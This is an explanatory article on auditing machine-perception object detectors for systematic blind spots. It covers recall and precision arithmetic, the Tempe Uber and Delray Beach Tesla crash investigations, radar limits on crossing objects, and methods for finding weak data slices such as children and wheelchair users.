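# Auditing machine perception for systematic blind spots in object detection

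## What is a systematic blind spot, and why do average scores hide it?

Machine perception is the use of sensors and software to work out what surrounds a machine. Object detection is the part that finds individual things (a pedestrian, a pallet, a crack in a weld) and reports where each one is. Driver-assistance systems, self-driving cars, warehouse robots, drones and factory inspection lines depend on it. Developers usually summarize a detector's performance as an average score over a large collection of test recordings.

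A systematic blind spot is a describable kind of object or condition that a system misses repeatedly, at a rate much higher than its average. A system can have an excellent average and still have a severe blind spot, mostly for arithmetic reasons. A perception audit looks for these blind spots and documents what the system fails to detect, so that others can check the result and act on it.

### From a signal to an action

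A camera focuses ambient light onto a grid of pixels, and software picks out objects by their colour and contour. This software is now almost always a neural network trained on labelled examples. A single camera does not measure distance, so the software has to estimate it. Cameras also emit no light, which makes them vulnerable to darkness, glare and the sudden change of light at a tunnel entrance.

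A lidar sends out laser light and times the reflections. The delay gives the distance, and a sweep across the scene gives a cloud of three-dimensional points. Lidar works at night, but the points thin out with distance, and falling snow produces dense clusters of points where there is no object.

Radar does the same with radio waves. It also measures how fast an object moves towards or away from the sensor, from the shift in the echo's frequency, and it works well in rain, fog and dust. However, it captures little fine detail. Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception*, note that one large public driving dataset has fewer than ten radar points per vehicle. Radar software typically registers a detection when an echo exceeds a threshold computed from the surrounding echoes, so it can miss a weak reflector beside a strong one.

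The raw signal then passes through several steps. When a person steps off a kerb, the software first marks a region of the data as containing something (detection) and labels it "pedestrian" (classification). Sensor fusion combines the results from camera, lidar and radar into one list of objects. Tracking links the entries for this person over time into a track, a running record of position and speed. Prediction extends the track into a likely path. A planner selects the vehicle's response to that path, and the controls brake or steer.

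In *Defining Object Detection Requirements for Safe Automated Driving*, Mori (2024) calls this modular design "sense-plan-act" and contrasts it with end-to-end systems, in which a neural network maps sensor data straight to a trajectory. With a modular system, an auditor can compare the object list with what was really on the road. An end-to-end system need not produce a readable list, so the auditor may have only the car's driving to examine. Even when there is a list, it can't show whether the car will respond safely to the objects on it. In the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, an automated test car's sensors picked up the pedestrian several seconds before impact, but the car did not brake in time.

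Automatic emergency braking (AEB), a driver-assistance function that brakes when it detects an imminent collision, is a short version of the same chain. A more automated system comes with an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, places, speeds, weather and light in which its developer intends it to operate. A shuttle's ODD might be six mapped streets, in daylight, below 30 km/h. The ODD matters to an auditor because it determines what the system has to be able to detect. A warehouse robot, for example, has little need to detect moose.

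### Counting what the system missed

Scoring requires ground truth, a record of what was present, which people usually make by drawing boxes around objects in the recordings. A real object that the system does not detect is a miss (a false negative), and a detection where there is no such object is a false alarm (a false positive). The detection rate, called recall in machine-learning papers, is the share of real objects that the system detects. Precision is the share of the system's detections that are correct. If a scene holds 100 pedestrians and the system reports 95, of which 90 are real, the detection rate is 90% and the precision is about 95%.

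Both numbers depend on the detector's confidence threshold, so a detection rate reported without it is incomplete. The detector gives each candidate object a confidence score, and the software discards candidates that score below a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold catches some objects that would otherwise be missed, but it also causes more false alarms. How far to lower it depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Zandi, Azami and colleagues (2026), in *ROD-Dataset*, built a collection of street images for systems that warn blind or distracted pedestrians about obstacles. They care most about the detection rate, because a false alarm there means a needless buzz from the phone, while a miss means walking into something. False alarms are much more serious for an AEB system on a motorway, where braking hard for nothing can cause a crash.

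The evaluator must also decide what counts as a hit, because a predicted box hardly ever matches the true one exactly. The usual test is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a pedestrian's true box measures 40 by 100 pixels, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The pedestrian counts as detected if the evaluator requires an IoU of at least 0.5, but if the threshold is 0.7, the same output counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

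A detection with a higher IoU can be less safe. Pandharipande and colleagues describe a tight box that leaves part of the object uncovered but has a higher IoU than a looser box that covers all of it. If the planner treats everything outside the box as free space, the looser box is safer.

Most published rankings reduce a detector's performance to a single figure, mean average precision. To calculate it, the evaluator varies the confidence threshold, plots precision against detection rate, averages the precision along the curve for each class of object, and then averages over the classes. The figure is good for ranking detectors but not much use for deciding whether one is fit for use on the road. Mori observes that the common measures report average performance without setting a minimum level that a system must reach.

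### Three problems with one name

Engineers use "blind spot" for three different things, and the remedies have little in common.

The driver's sense of the term is an area that no mirror, or no sensor, covers. Uecker and Zöllner (2024), in *Can You See Me Now?*, measure such gaps in simulation. They give a virtual car a set of cameras or lidars and, at each time step, place an additional reference lidar at a random position around the car. The reference lidar is there because an empty patch in the car's own data is ambiguous: perhaps the sensors do not reach it, or perhaps nothing is there. For every point $q$ that the reference lidar records, they compute the distance to the nearest point $p$ recorded by the car's own sensors,

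$$r(q) = \min_p \lVert q - p \rVert ,$$

and read $r$ as the radius of the hole in coverage around $q$. For a car with one forward camera and two rear-facing ones on the mirrors, the car's own body left large holes just ahead of the bonnet and behind the vehicle. A coverage gap of this kind swallows wheelchairs and lorries alike, and the cure is to move a sensor or add one.

Other misses are random. A detector misses a person in one video frame, for no identifiable reason, and detects the same person a tenth of a second later. Every detector does this, and tracking software largely compensates for these misses by continuing the person's track across the gap.

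A systematic blind spot is a repeatable miss tied to a condition that someone can describe, and it is the subject here. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, make the idea exact. Score each object $i$ with $e_i = 1$ if the system gets it wrong and $e_i = 0$ if it gets it right. For a slice $S$, a subset of the test data that shares some property, the error rate is the average

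$$\bar{e}_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} e_i ,$$

and the slice is weak if this is significantly worse than the same average over the whole test set. They add that the inequality alone is worthless. Anyone can gather up all the missed objects, call them a slice and obtain an error rate of 100%, having learned nothing. The slice needs a description, such as "pedestrians more than 90% hidden", that picks out its members without reference to the errors. With a description, a developer knows which images to collect, an operator knows what to avoid, and a second auditor can repeat the test.

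*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that several pedestrian detectors missed people seen from the side more often than people facing towards or away from the camera. They also missed people standing with their legs together more often than people in mid-stride. A person standing with their legs together is often waiting at a crossing.

The difference between random and systematic misses is clearest across consecutive frames. Suppose a detector misses 40% of objects of some kind in any single frame. If the misses were independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing the same object five times running would be $0.4^5$, about 1%, and tracking would compensate for nearly all of them. But a wheelchair user has the same outline in all five frames, so whatever caused the miss in the first will probably cause another in the fifth. In the worst case, the system reliably detects six wheelchair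 users in ten and never detects the other four.

Some misses look random only because nobody has yet identified the condition that causes them, so auditors also search for slices of the data that nobody thought to define.

### How 97.2% can hide a failure

In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 pedestrians, 200 use wheelchairs. The system detects 60% of the wheelchair users and 98% of the other pedestrians.

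| Group | Present | Detected | Missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other pedestrians | 9,800 | 9,604 | 196 | 98% |
| Wheelchair users | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| All pedestrians | 10,000 | 9,724 | 276 | 97.2% |

Wheelchair users make up 2% of the people but 29% of the misses, so the system is twenty times as likely to miss a wheelchair user as anyone else. This difference can't be worked out from the average score.

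The reason is that the overall rate is a weighted average. If a slice makes up a share $s$ of the test set, then

$$R = (1-s)\,r_{\text{others}} + s\,r_{\text{slice}} ,$$

so nothing that happens inside the slice can move $R$ by more than $s$. With $s = 0.02$, a system that missed every single wheelchair user would still score 96.0%, and one that treated them like everyone else would score 98.0%. The whole range from total blindness to parity fits into two percentage points.

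The problem gets worse when developers use the average to decide what to change. Suppose a software update raises the detection rate for other pedestrians from 98% to 98.5% but lowers it for wheelchair users from 60% to 40%. The overall rate rises to 97.3%, so a team that looked only at that number would consider the update an improvement and ship it.

Giving each class equal weight makes a blind spot easier to see, but the average can still hide it. Zandi and colleagues tested six small detectors on 25 classes of street obstacle and reported overall detection rates between 0.87 and 0.89. These rates are unweighted averages of the 25 class rates, so a rare class counts as much as a common one, unlike in the wheelchair example. The detectors found every fire hydrant but only about 66% of the dustbins. If they had missed every dustbin, the overall rate would have dropped by less than three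 percentage points.

The weakness on dustbins looks systematic, since all six detectors scored between 64% and 68%. A shortage of examples does not explain it, because the collection has 1,549 labelled dustbins and only 255 fire hydrants. Zandi and colleagues attribute the difference to appearance, because hydrants look much alike and dustbins vary a great deal between cities and between image sources. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and the perfect score on hydrants may have another explanation. All 255 hydrants came from the researchers' own photographs, so the test hydrants may simply resemble the training ones. The test set also contained only 25 hydrants.

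A table of detection rates by class would not reveal failures on wheelchair users, because they are labelled "pedestrian" like everyone else. This problem appeared early in medical imaging. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019) pointed out that a single label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different, and that the larger subsets can dominate the score. They found performance gaps of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. The weak subsets tended to be rare, badly labelled, hard to tell apart, or missing some incidental cue that the software had come to rely on.

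Averages also treat all misses as equal. Pandharipande and colleagues criticize this because missing a pedestrian 150 metres away counts the same as missing one directly in front of the bumper, although only the second miss poses an immediate danger. Slices can fix this too, if the test data include distance. Newer protocols such as *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) report results for slices alongside the usual totals.

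### What makes an examination an audit

A system with a blind spot can miss a wheelchair even when its camera works and its software runs exactly as written. Pandharipande and colleagues describe how the car industry's safety standards treat such failures separately from malfunctions. ISO 26262 covers hardware faults and conventional software errors, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that come from the limits of a system in working order. Checking for faults will not reveal a blind spot, so someone has to look specifically for what the system fails to detect.

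Developers constantly look for blind spots, and they have the best data for finding them. In everyday testing, they are trying to improve the product and can change the test set as they go, whereas an auditor sets the scope in writing beforehand, specifying the system, software version and conditions to be examined. The auditor should also have no stake in a good result. An audit can be done by an outside body or by an in-house team that does not answer to the people who built the detector, though outsiders have less reason to trust an in-house team.

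Audits differ most in how much data the auditor can access. Access ranges from a finished car and a test track to the sensor recordings, object lists and ground truth, with which the auditor can recompute every rate. An audit's result must also have a consequence, such as a rating, an approval, a restriction on where the system may run, or a recall (a manufacturer's formal remedy for a safety defect). If nobody has to act on a list of weaknesses, it is research rather than an audit, though it is still worth having.

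Several kinds of organisation do this work. In Europe, technical services test vehicles for the approval authorities before sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigates suspected defects afterwards. Consumer programmes such as Euro NCAP test automatic emergency braking on production cars using dummy pedestrians and publish the scores. Independent assessors examine industrial machines and robots.

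Academic researchers produce much of the published evidence on slices, but they mostly test detectors that anyone can download, as Gannamaneni and colleagues did. A buyer can learn from their results that a kind of weakness exists, but not whether a particular car has it. The consumer programmes test the actual car, but when it fails to brake for a dummy, the track result alone does not show whether the system missed the dummy or detected it and braked too late. Finding out requires the car's internal logs, which usually belong to the manufacturer.

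## Why do systems miss objects that cross their path?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's internal logs from Uber. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of how the software labelled her and where it predicted she would go.

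### How the software lost her path

The car was in the right-hand lane, travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s). The pedestrian walked out from the central median, on the car's left, where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB gives the car's distance at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before impact, and the other distances below are calculated from the car's recorded speed.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Distance left |
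|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | 107 m |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Static | 100 m |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | 80 m |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | 74 m |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the left lane | 72 to 52 m |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | 50 m |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | 48 m |
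| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | 28 m |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 22 m |

The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked an object at her position until the crash but never labelled it a pedestrian.

The wrong labels mattered because the software used them to predict paths. It gave each kind of object a typical goal and combined that goal with the object's tracking history. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the history and treated her as a new object. Having only one position and no speed for her, it predicted that she would stay where she was. If a label lasted a little longer, the software built up a new history, but it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. The prediction therefore alternated between a stationary object and one travelling up the lane next to the car. Neither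 path crossed the car's, so neither prediction triggered braking.

The software assigned no goal to objects labeled "other". It treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way.

Even the correct label would have only partly solved the problem, because Uber's software did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only if it detected them continuously and kept the label "pedestrian" throughout. Without a crossing goal, the software had only her tracking history to predict where she was going, and it discarded that history each time it changed her label.

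Uber's software made no provision for people crossing mid-block, although the company could have anticipated people crossing there. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block, and Uber had trained the operators for such crossings.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 m/s², about 0.7 g. From a speed $v$, a car braking at a constant rate $a$ stops in

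$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 27 \text{ m},$$

using the car's speed 1.2 seconds before impact. Only 22 m remained by then, which was the first time the software predicted a collision. At 2.6 seconds, with the car moving slightly faster, it needed about 28 m and had roughly 50 m. A system that had predicted her path correctly at that point could have stopped within its own limits.

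This calculation is generous because it assumes full braking at once. Uber also limited jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². This increases the stopping distance at 2.6 seconds to about 42 m and moves the last chance to stop to about 2.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB similarly concluded from braking tests at the site that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking hard about 2 seconds before impact.

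At 1.5 seconds, the software labelled her "other", predicted that she would stay still and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. That plan was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later.

The software then began what Uber called action suppression. For one second, without alerting the operator, it withheld braking while it checked that the hazard was real and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After that second, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits. It could not avoid the collision, so it sounded an alert and began a plan for a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

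By the same arithmetic, braking at a full 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. With the jerk limit in force, it would have been about 35 mph. Removing the one-second delay would therefore have achieved little unless Uber also let the brakes come on faster.

Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted AEB during automated driving because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and because the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. AEB avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it is better evidence about Volvo's braking logic than about whether its sensors would have detected her that night.

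The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, its weak oversight of operators and the pedestrian's crossing while impaired among the contributing factors. In its findings, the NTSB described the software's failure to classify the pedestrian or predict her path as a known kind of limitation that Uber had not managed adequately.

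### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then its software kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point. Uber had removed action suppression, allowed emergency braking even when it would only make a crash less severe, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. Volvo's AEB now stayed on. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) recounts that in 2019 prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable and the company settled a civil case with the victim's family.

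Uber reran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software. The software correctly labelled the pedestrian from 88 m away, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. This is good evidence that Uber repaired this fault, but the company ran the test itself, on an event its engineers already knew in detail. Uber also reported no increase in false emergency braking after it removed the delay, but that result comes from driving at 25 mph or less. At the time of the crash, Uber had been testing at up to 45 mph.

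### The trailer in Delray Beach

On 1 March 2019, shortly before dawn, a Tesla Model 3 was heading south on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida, at 69 mph. A lorry pulled out of a farm driveway on the right and crossed the highway at about 11 mph. The car went under the lorry's semitrailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. He had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and speed control, about ten seconds before the crash. The car gave no collision warning, and neither the driver nor the car braked.

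The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, completed in January 2020, relies on Tesla for its account of the software. Tesla said that Autopilot's vision system did not consistently detect and track the truck as it crossed. Automatic emergency braking on this car required the radar and camera detections to match, and they never did.

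Tesla also told the NTSB that the collision warning and AEB were not designed to respond to crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. AEB might therefore not have acted even if the camera had tracked the trailer perfectly. The brief has no timeline of labels and tracks like the one for Tempe, so an outsider can't work out when the software first detected the trailer or how often it lost track of it.

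According to the owner's manual, Autopilot was for limited-access highways without cross traffic. This stretch of US 441 had 34 side roads and driveways within five miles, and the software let the driver switch Autopilot on anyway. In another investigation, Tesla argued that such limits do not apply to a driver-assistance system, because the driver decides where to use it.

The NTSB blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on automation. It also criticized Tesla for not restricting Autopilot to suitable roads, which the NTSB had recommended after a similar 2016 crash in Williston, Florida. Less changed afterwards than after the Tempe crash, at least at first. When the NTSB finished its brief, Tesla had not formally answered that recommendation, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had said it did not plan to develop a way to check for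 such restrictions.

### Why radar struggles with sideways motion

The geometry of crossing makes detection harder for any vehicle. The NTSB did not attribute either crash to the effects described here, and in Tempe, radar detected the pedestrian before any other sensor did.

Radar measures speed from the Doppler shift, which depends only on the radial part of an object's motion, the part directly towards or away from the sensor. The tangential (sideways) part produces no shift. Suppose a car drives at speed $v$ and an object crosses the road at right angles at speed $u$, approaching the car's path. If the object is at an angle $\theta$ from straight ahead, the radar measures a closing speed of

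$$v\cos\theta + u\sin\theta .$$

A signpost in the same direction would give $v\cos\theta$. The radar can distinguish the moving object from the signpost only by the difference, $u\sin\theta$, which is small when the object is nearly straight ahead. If the object moves exactly at right angles to the line of sight, it has the same Doppler shift as stationary clutter.

At the Delray Beach speeds and an angle of 9° (explained below), the closing speed is 31.2 m/s for the trailer and 30.5 m/s for a signpost. The trailer was moving at almost 5 m/s, but its Doppler shift would have differed from the background's by less than 1 m/s. *SAFERad* (2025) puts the velocity resolution of most automotive radars at around 0.25 m/s, so a radar could in principle separate the trailer from the background. A person walking at 1.4 m/s in front of a car travelling at 20 m/s would be harder to separate, because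 the difference is only about 0.1 m/s.

Small differences matter because some radar software deliberately discards returns from stationary objects. When the radar is moving, buildings and parked cars also produce Doppler shifts, and their returns can overwhelm those from moving objects. *RaMOD* (Fang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that estimates the car's own motion, calculates the Doppler shift that a stationary object would have in each direction, and suppresses returns close to that shift. Overall, it outperformed the other raw-radar methods in the paper's comparison, but the suppressed region is also where a crossing object's return is likely to be. A long vehicle seen from the side is somewhat less likely to be suppressed, because its front and rear lie in different directions from the radar and so return slightly different shifts.

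When RaMOD estimates an object's speed over the ground, it also assumes that the object is moving along the road. Uber's software made much the same assumption about vehicles and bicycles in traffic lanes. The assumption is usually right, so errors on crossing objects have little effect on an average.

The same group's later system, RadarOSV, tries to estimate sideways motion from the change in an object's position over three radar frames. Fang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report in *RadarOSV* that it labelled 91.3% of moving objects in the test set as moving. In one failure they show, a car was crossing at 5.9 m/s, with a radial speed of only 1.5 m/s, and the system estimated its speed at 1.2 m/s. They give two reasons. First, the three frames span only 0.2 seconds, in which an object moving sideways at 2 m/s covers 0.4 m, less than the radar can resolve at 30 m. Second, few objects in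 their data cross the road, so the network had little to learn from. More crossing examples might help with the second problem, but the first needs a longer observation or a radar with finer resolution.

Shifrin, Tabrikian and Bilik (2025), in *Tangential Velocity Estimation Using Near-Field Automotive Radar Model*, explain that conventional automotive radars cannot measure sideways speed directly, so systems usually infer it by tracking the object over time, which delays the response. They propose putting two widely separated antenna arrays on the same car to pick up small differences in the echo caused by sideways motion, but they have tested this only in simulation.

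Because of this dependence on tracking, losing an object's history is particularly harmful when the object is crossing the system's path. If software discards the history of a car ahead in the same lane, the next radar measurement restores most of what the software needs, because nearly all the car's motion is radial. If it discards the history of a pedestrian crossing the road, it has to start measuring her sideways movement from scratch.

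### Why an object on a collision course seems to stay still

If two vehicles moving at constant speeds are going to collide, each stays in the same direction as seen from the other. A time $\tau$ before the impact, the car still has $v\tau$ to travel along the road and the crossing object has $u\tau$ to travel across it. The object's direction from the car, its bearing, satisfies

$$\tan\theta = \frac{u\tau}{v\tau} = \frac{u}{v},$$

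so the time cancels and the angle never changes. For 11 mph and 69 mph it is about 9°. Sailors use the same rule to recognize a collision course.

In a forward camera's image, the point on the trailer that the car will hit stays in one place while the trailer grows around it. The growth is slow at first. The trailer's apparent width roughly doubles between four and two seconds before impact, and doubles again in the next second. Software that identifies hazards by their movement across the image has little movement to detect until late. An object that will pass safely ahead or behind drifts across the image, so it is easier to notice.

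The constant bearing also makes misses repeat, because the camera views the object from the same angle in every frame and a detector that is weak on side views has the same difficulty each time. Tracking cannot bridge the gaps if there are hardly any detections to connect, as with the wheelchair users in the earlier example. The bearing is less constant in real collisions, since drivers accelerate and a 16-metre trailer covers a wide range of angles at close range, but the effect is strongest at a distance, when braking would still help.

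### What an audit has to measure

The Tempe crash also shows that a detection rate can reveal little about how a system handles a crossing object. From 5.6 seconds before impact, the system would score close to 100% if an evaluator counted any detection at the pedestrian's position as a hit, but zero if the evaluator required the correct label. Neither score shows that the software first predicted a collision when the car was only 22 m away.

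An audit of crossing objects therefore needs the time of the first stable track, which is when the system begins to follow the object without interruption and with its position and velocity inside a stated tolerance. The auditor compares the vehicle's distance from the object at that moment with the distance the vehicle needs to stop. In Tempe, the first detection came at 107 m, and the car could have stopped in about 42 m even if the brakes were applied gradually. The system therefore had about 65 m in which to establish a stable track, but it never established one.

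Missing an object for only a few frames can also cause a collision, even though it would hardly affect the detection rate. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated run of Apollo, an open-source driving system, in which the software detected a pedestrian and then lost them for a few frames. During those frames it planned a new route that ignored the pedestrian, and by the time it detected them again it was too late to avoid a collision.

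The auditor should also count label changes and check whether the system keeps tracking the object when its label changes. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) use the Tempe crash to argue, in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, that frame-by-frame scoring is inadequate. They developed a formal language for rules that software can check against recorded perception data. One rule requires the system to label a new object within one second and keep that label until the object disappears. A looser version requires the right label in only four frames out of five.

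The Tempe system would have failed the strict rule 4.2 seconds before impact, when the car was still 80 m away. The check needs no ground truth, because it compares the system's output only with itself. An auditor could have run it on the logs of Uber's earlier trips on the route, and any trips that included people crossing mid-block might have exposed the problem before the crash. The strict rule will also flag harmless changes. In a short sequence from KITTI, a public driving dataset, Hekmatnejad and colleagues found a cyclist whose label changed to pedestrian within a tenth of a second. Whether such a change matters depends on what the software does with the object's history.

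A stable label can still be wrong, or lead to a wrong prediction, so the audit also needs the path error. If the system predicts at time $t$ that an object will be at $\hat{p}$ after a further $h$ seconds, and it is really at $p$, the error is

$$e_h(t) = \lVert \hat{p}(t+h) - p(t+h) \rVert .$$

The interval $h$ should be at least as long as the vehicle takes to stop, which was about three seconds at Tempe's speed and braking limit, not counting the time the brakes take to reach full force. An audit should report errors across the road separately from errors along the lane. If the software predicts that a walking person will stand still, it will be wrong by about 4 m after three seconds. An error of that size along the lane might be harmless for a car far ahead, but across the road it can put a pedestrian in the wrong lane.

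Auditors have to report all of these measurements separately for crossing objects, because objects moving along the road will otherwise dominate the average. They also need the false-alarm rate from the same software version. A developer can improve every figure for crossing pedestrians by predicting that anyone near the kerb will step out, but the car would then brake constantly. Track tests with crossing dummies do not supply these figures unless the auditor also has the car's logs.

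## How do auditors find blind spots they did not expect?

Most audits start from a list of things to check. Uber could have measured how its software handled people crossing mid-block, but only if someone had put such crossings on the list. Auditors also have to look for weaknesses missing from the list and for real objects missing from the ground truth.

### Starting from a list of hazards

A hazard analysis describes what could go wrong for a system where it will operate, and each hazard suggests a slice to test. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC), a protocol for auditors who have more recordings than people can inspect.

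Hüger first asked a language model for 15 to 25 slices, meaning conditions in which a camera-based detector might miss pedestrians in German city traffic. Each slice had to come with a reason and a simple way to recognize it in the data. Hüger then cut the list by hand to six: night, people partly hidden by vehicles, small or distant people, motion blur, glare and dense crowds. Hüger dropped a slice for crosswalks because no simple signal could reliably identify a crosswalk.

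Each slice $i$ has a weight,

$$w_i \propto \frac{\text{severity}_i \times \text{exposure}_i \times \text{overreliance}_i}{\text{detectability}_i} ,$$

where exposure is how plausible the condition is in the operational design domain, and overreliance is the risk that a good average score leads people to trust the system too much. The weights are judgements, not measurements. Hüger gave 0.23 to people hidden by vehicles, 0.19 to night, 0.15 to small or distant people and 0.05 to blur. A frame's risk score is the sum of the weights of its slices, so a frame with a distant pedestrian behind a parked van scores 0.38. The auditor inspects the frames with the highest scores.

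In the prototype, Hüger scored 1,000 frames from a public driving dataset and selected the top 200. Of these, 98.5% belonged to at least one slice and contained at least one missed pedestrian. The same was true of 34.0% of 200 random frames and 35.0% of frames chosen by a simple hand-written rule.

This comparison makes the method look better than it is. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 had a risk score of zero and could not count, even if the detector missed something in them. A random sample could therefore be expected to reach at most about 37%. It reached 34%, so nearly every frame in a slice contained a miss. The detector was a very small public model that missed 95.5% of the labelled pedestrians in the random sample, which made misses easy to find.

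A bigger problem is that Hüger tagged frames with hidden, distant or crowded pedestrians using the output of the same detector that was under test. If the detector detected nobody in a frame, the frame could not receive any of these three tags. An auditor most needs to see the frames in which the detector missed everyone, but these scored zero unless they were dark, blurred or full of glare. The detection rate was higher in the "risky" set than in the random one, at 12.7% against 4.5%, partly because the selection favoured frames in which the detector had found someone. Hüger warns that such tags can share the detector's failures. An auditor can reduce the problem by tagging with a different detector or with human labels.

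The protocol's reporting rule is more convincing. Only two of the 1,000 frames showed night scenes and only three had glare. None of the glare frames ranked in the top 200. RISC requires the auditor to state next to the results that the evidence on these slices is weak. Otherwise a reader could mistake a lack of night-time data for good performance at night.

### Gaps between groups of people

Auditors can also choose slices by age, skin tone or mobility aid. Driving datasets rarely record these, so researchers have to add the labels themselves.

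The evidence of a blind spot is strongest for children. Brandao (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found that all 24 top-performing methods missed children more often than adults. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, labelled pedestrians in four datasets of driving images and tested eight more recent detectors. *Bias Behind the Wheel*, a revised version of that paper, reports that the detectors missed an average of 43.9% of 591 children and 23.8% of 19,524 adults. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

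The gap between children and adults averages 20 percentage points, but detectors differ widely in how much more likely they are to miss a child than an adult. The detector that did worst on adults missed 61% of children and 45% of adults, so it was 1.4 times as likely to miss a child. Cascade R-CNN, which did best on adults, missed 27% of children and 5% of adults, so it was about five times as likely to miss a child.

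Researchers disagree about why detectors miss children more often. Brandao suggested that the training data contain too few children, who are often in school when the cameras are running, but also noted that children are smaller and move in more varied ways. Li and colleagues point to size, because both children and missed pedestrians tend to have small bounding boxes. To separate the two explanations, an auditor would have to compare children with adults who appear equally tall in the image. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* reports a similar check for posture, in which every gap kept its direction when the tests included only pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall.

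If a detector missed more children than adults only because children are smaller, children would still be in danger. A 1.2 m child at 20 m appears as tall as a 1.8 m adult at 30 m, so the car would have to be a third closer to detect the child than to detect the adult. The remedy in that case would be a sharper camera, and adding pictures of children to the training data would do little.

Concern that detectors perform worse on darker-skinned people goes back to a 2019 paper by Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, which *Beyond Overall Accuracy* cites for 2.8% lower precision on darker-skinned people in low light. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones, and put the finding in the title. In the revised version, detectors missed light-skinned pedestrians slightly more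 often, by an average of 0.44 points, which is not significant. Both versions use 789 dark-skinned and 2,724 light-skinned pedestrians, so a larger sample can't explain the reversal.

The newest check, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), found detection rates of about 0.82 to 0.83 across demographic groups for a recent general-purpose detector, with slightly better results for darker skin. It used general photographs, not driving images. Current evidence therefore doesn't support a general skin-tone gap, but little of it covers unlit roads, where the concern began. Li and colleagues' published night-time percentages imply a sample of only 119 dark-skinned pedestrians.

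There is hardly any evidence on mobility aids. Sharma, Hade and Tian (2024), in *Comparison of Deep Object Detectors on a New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*, collected 2,000 images, mostly from the internet, with 942 boxes around people using wheelchairs, walkers, scooters, crutches or canes. They trained five detectors on these images, and all five scored higher on this group than on any other, perhaps because the aids have regular shapes. This suggests that detectors can learn the category from several hundred examples. However, people with mobility aids account for 16% of the boxes, a far larger share than on most streets, so the result does not show how often a detector trained on ordinary street images misses a wheelchair user.

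As usual in academic work on slices, none of these studies tested a production car.

### Searching for slices nobody listed

Automated slice discovery uses software to propose the slices as well as test them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, state the usual criterion, which resembles the earlier definition of a weak slice but sets an explicit margin $\tau$. The mean error $\ell$ over the objects $u$ in the slice $S$ must exceed the overall mean by more than $\tau$:

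$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(u) \mid u \in S] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(u)] > \tau .$$

For the wheelchair users in the earlier example, the difference is 37 percentage points, which would exceed any sensible margin.

Auditors can easily check the inequality for a given slice, but they have difficulty finding candidate slices that have a description. If they search through thousands of candidates, some will also fail by chance, so they have to correct for the number tested.

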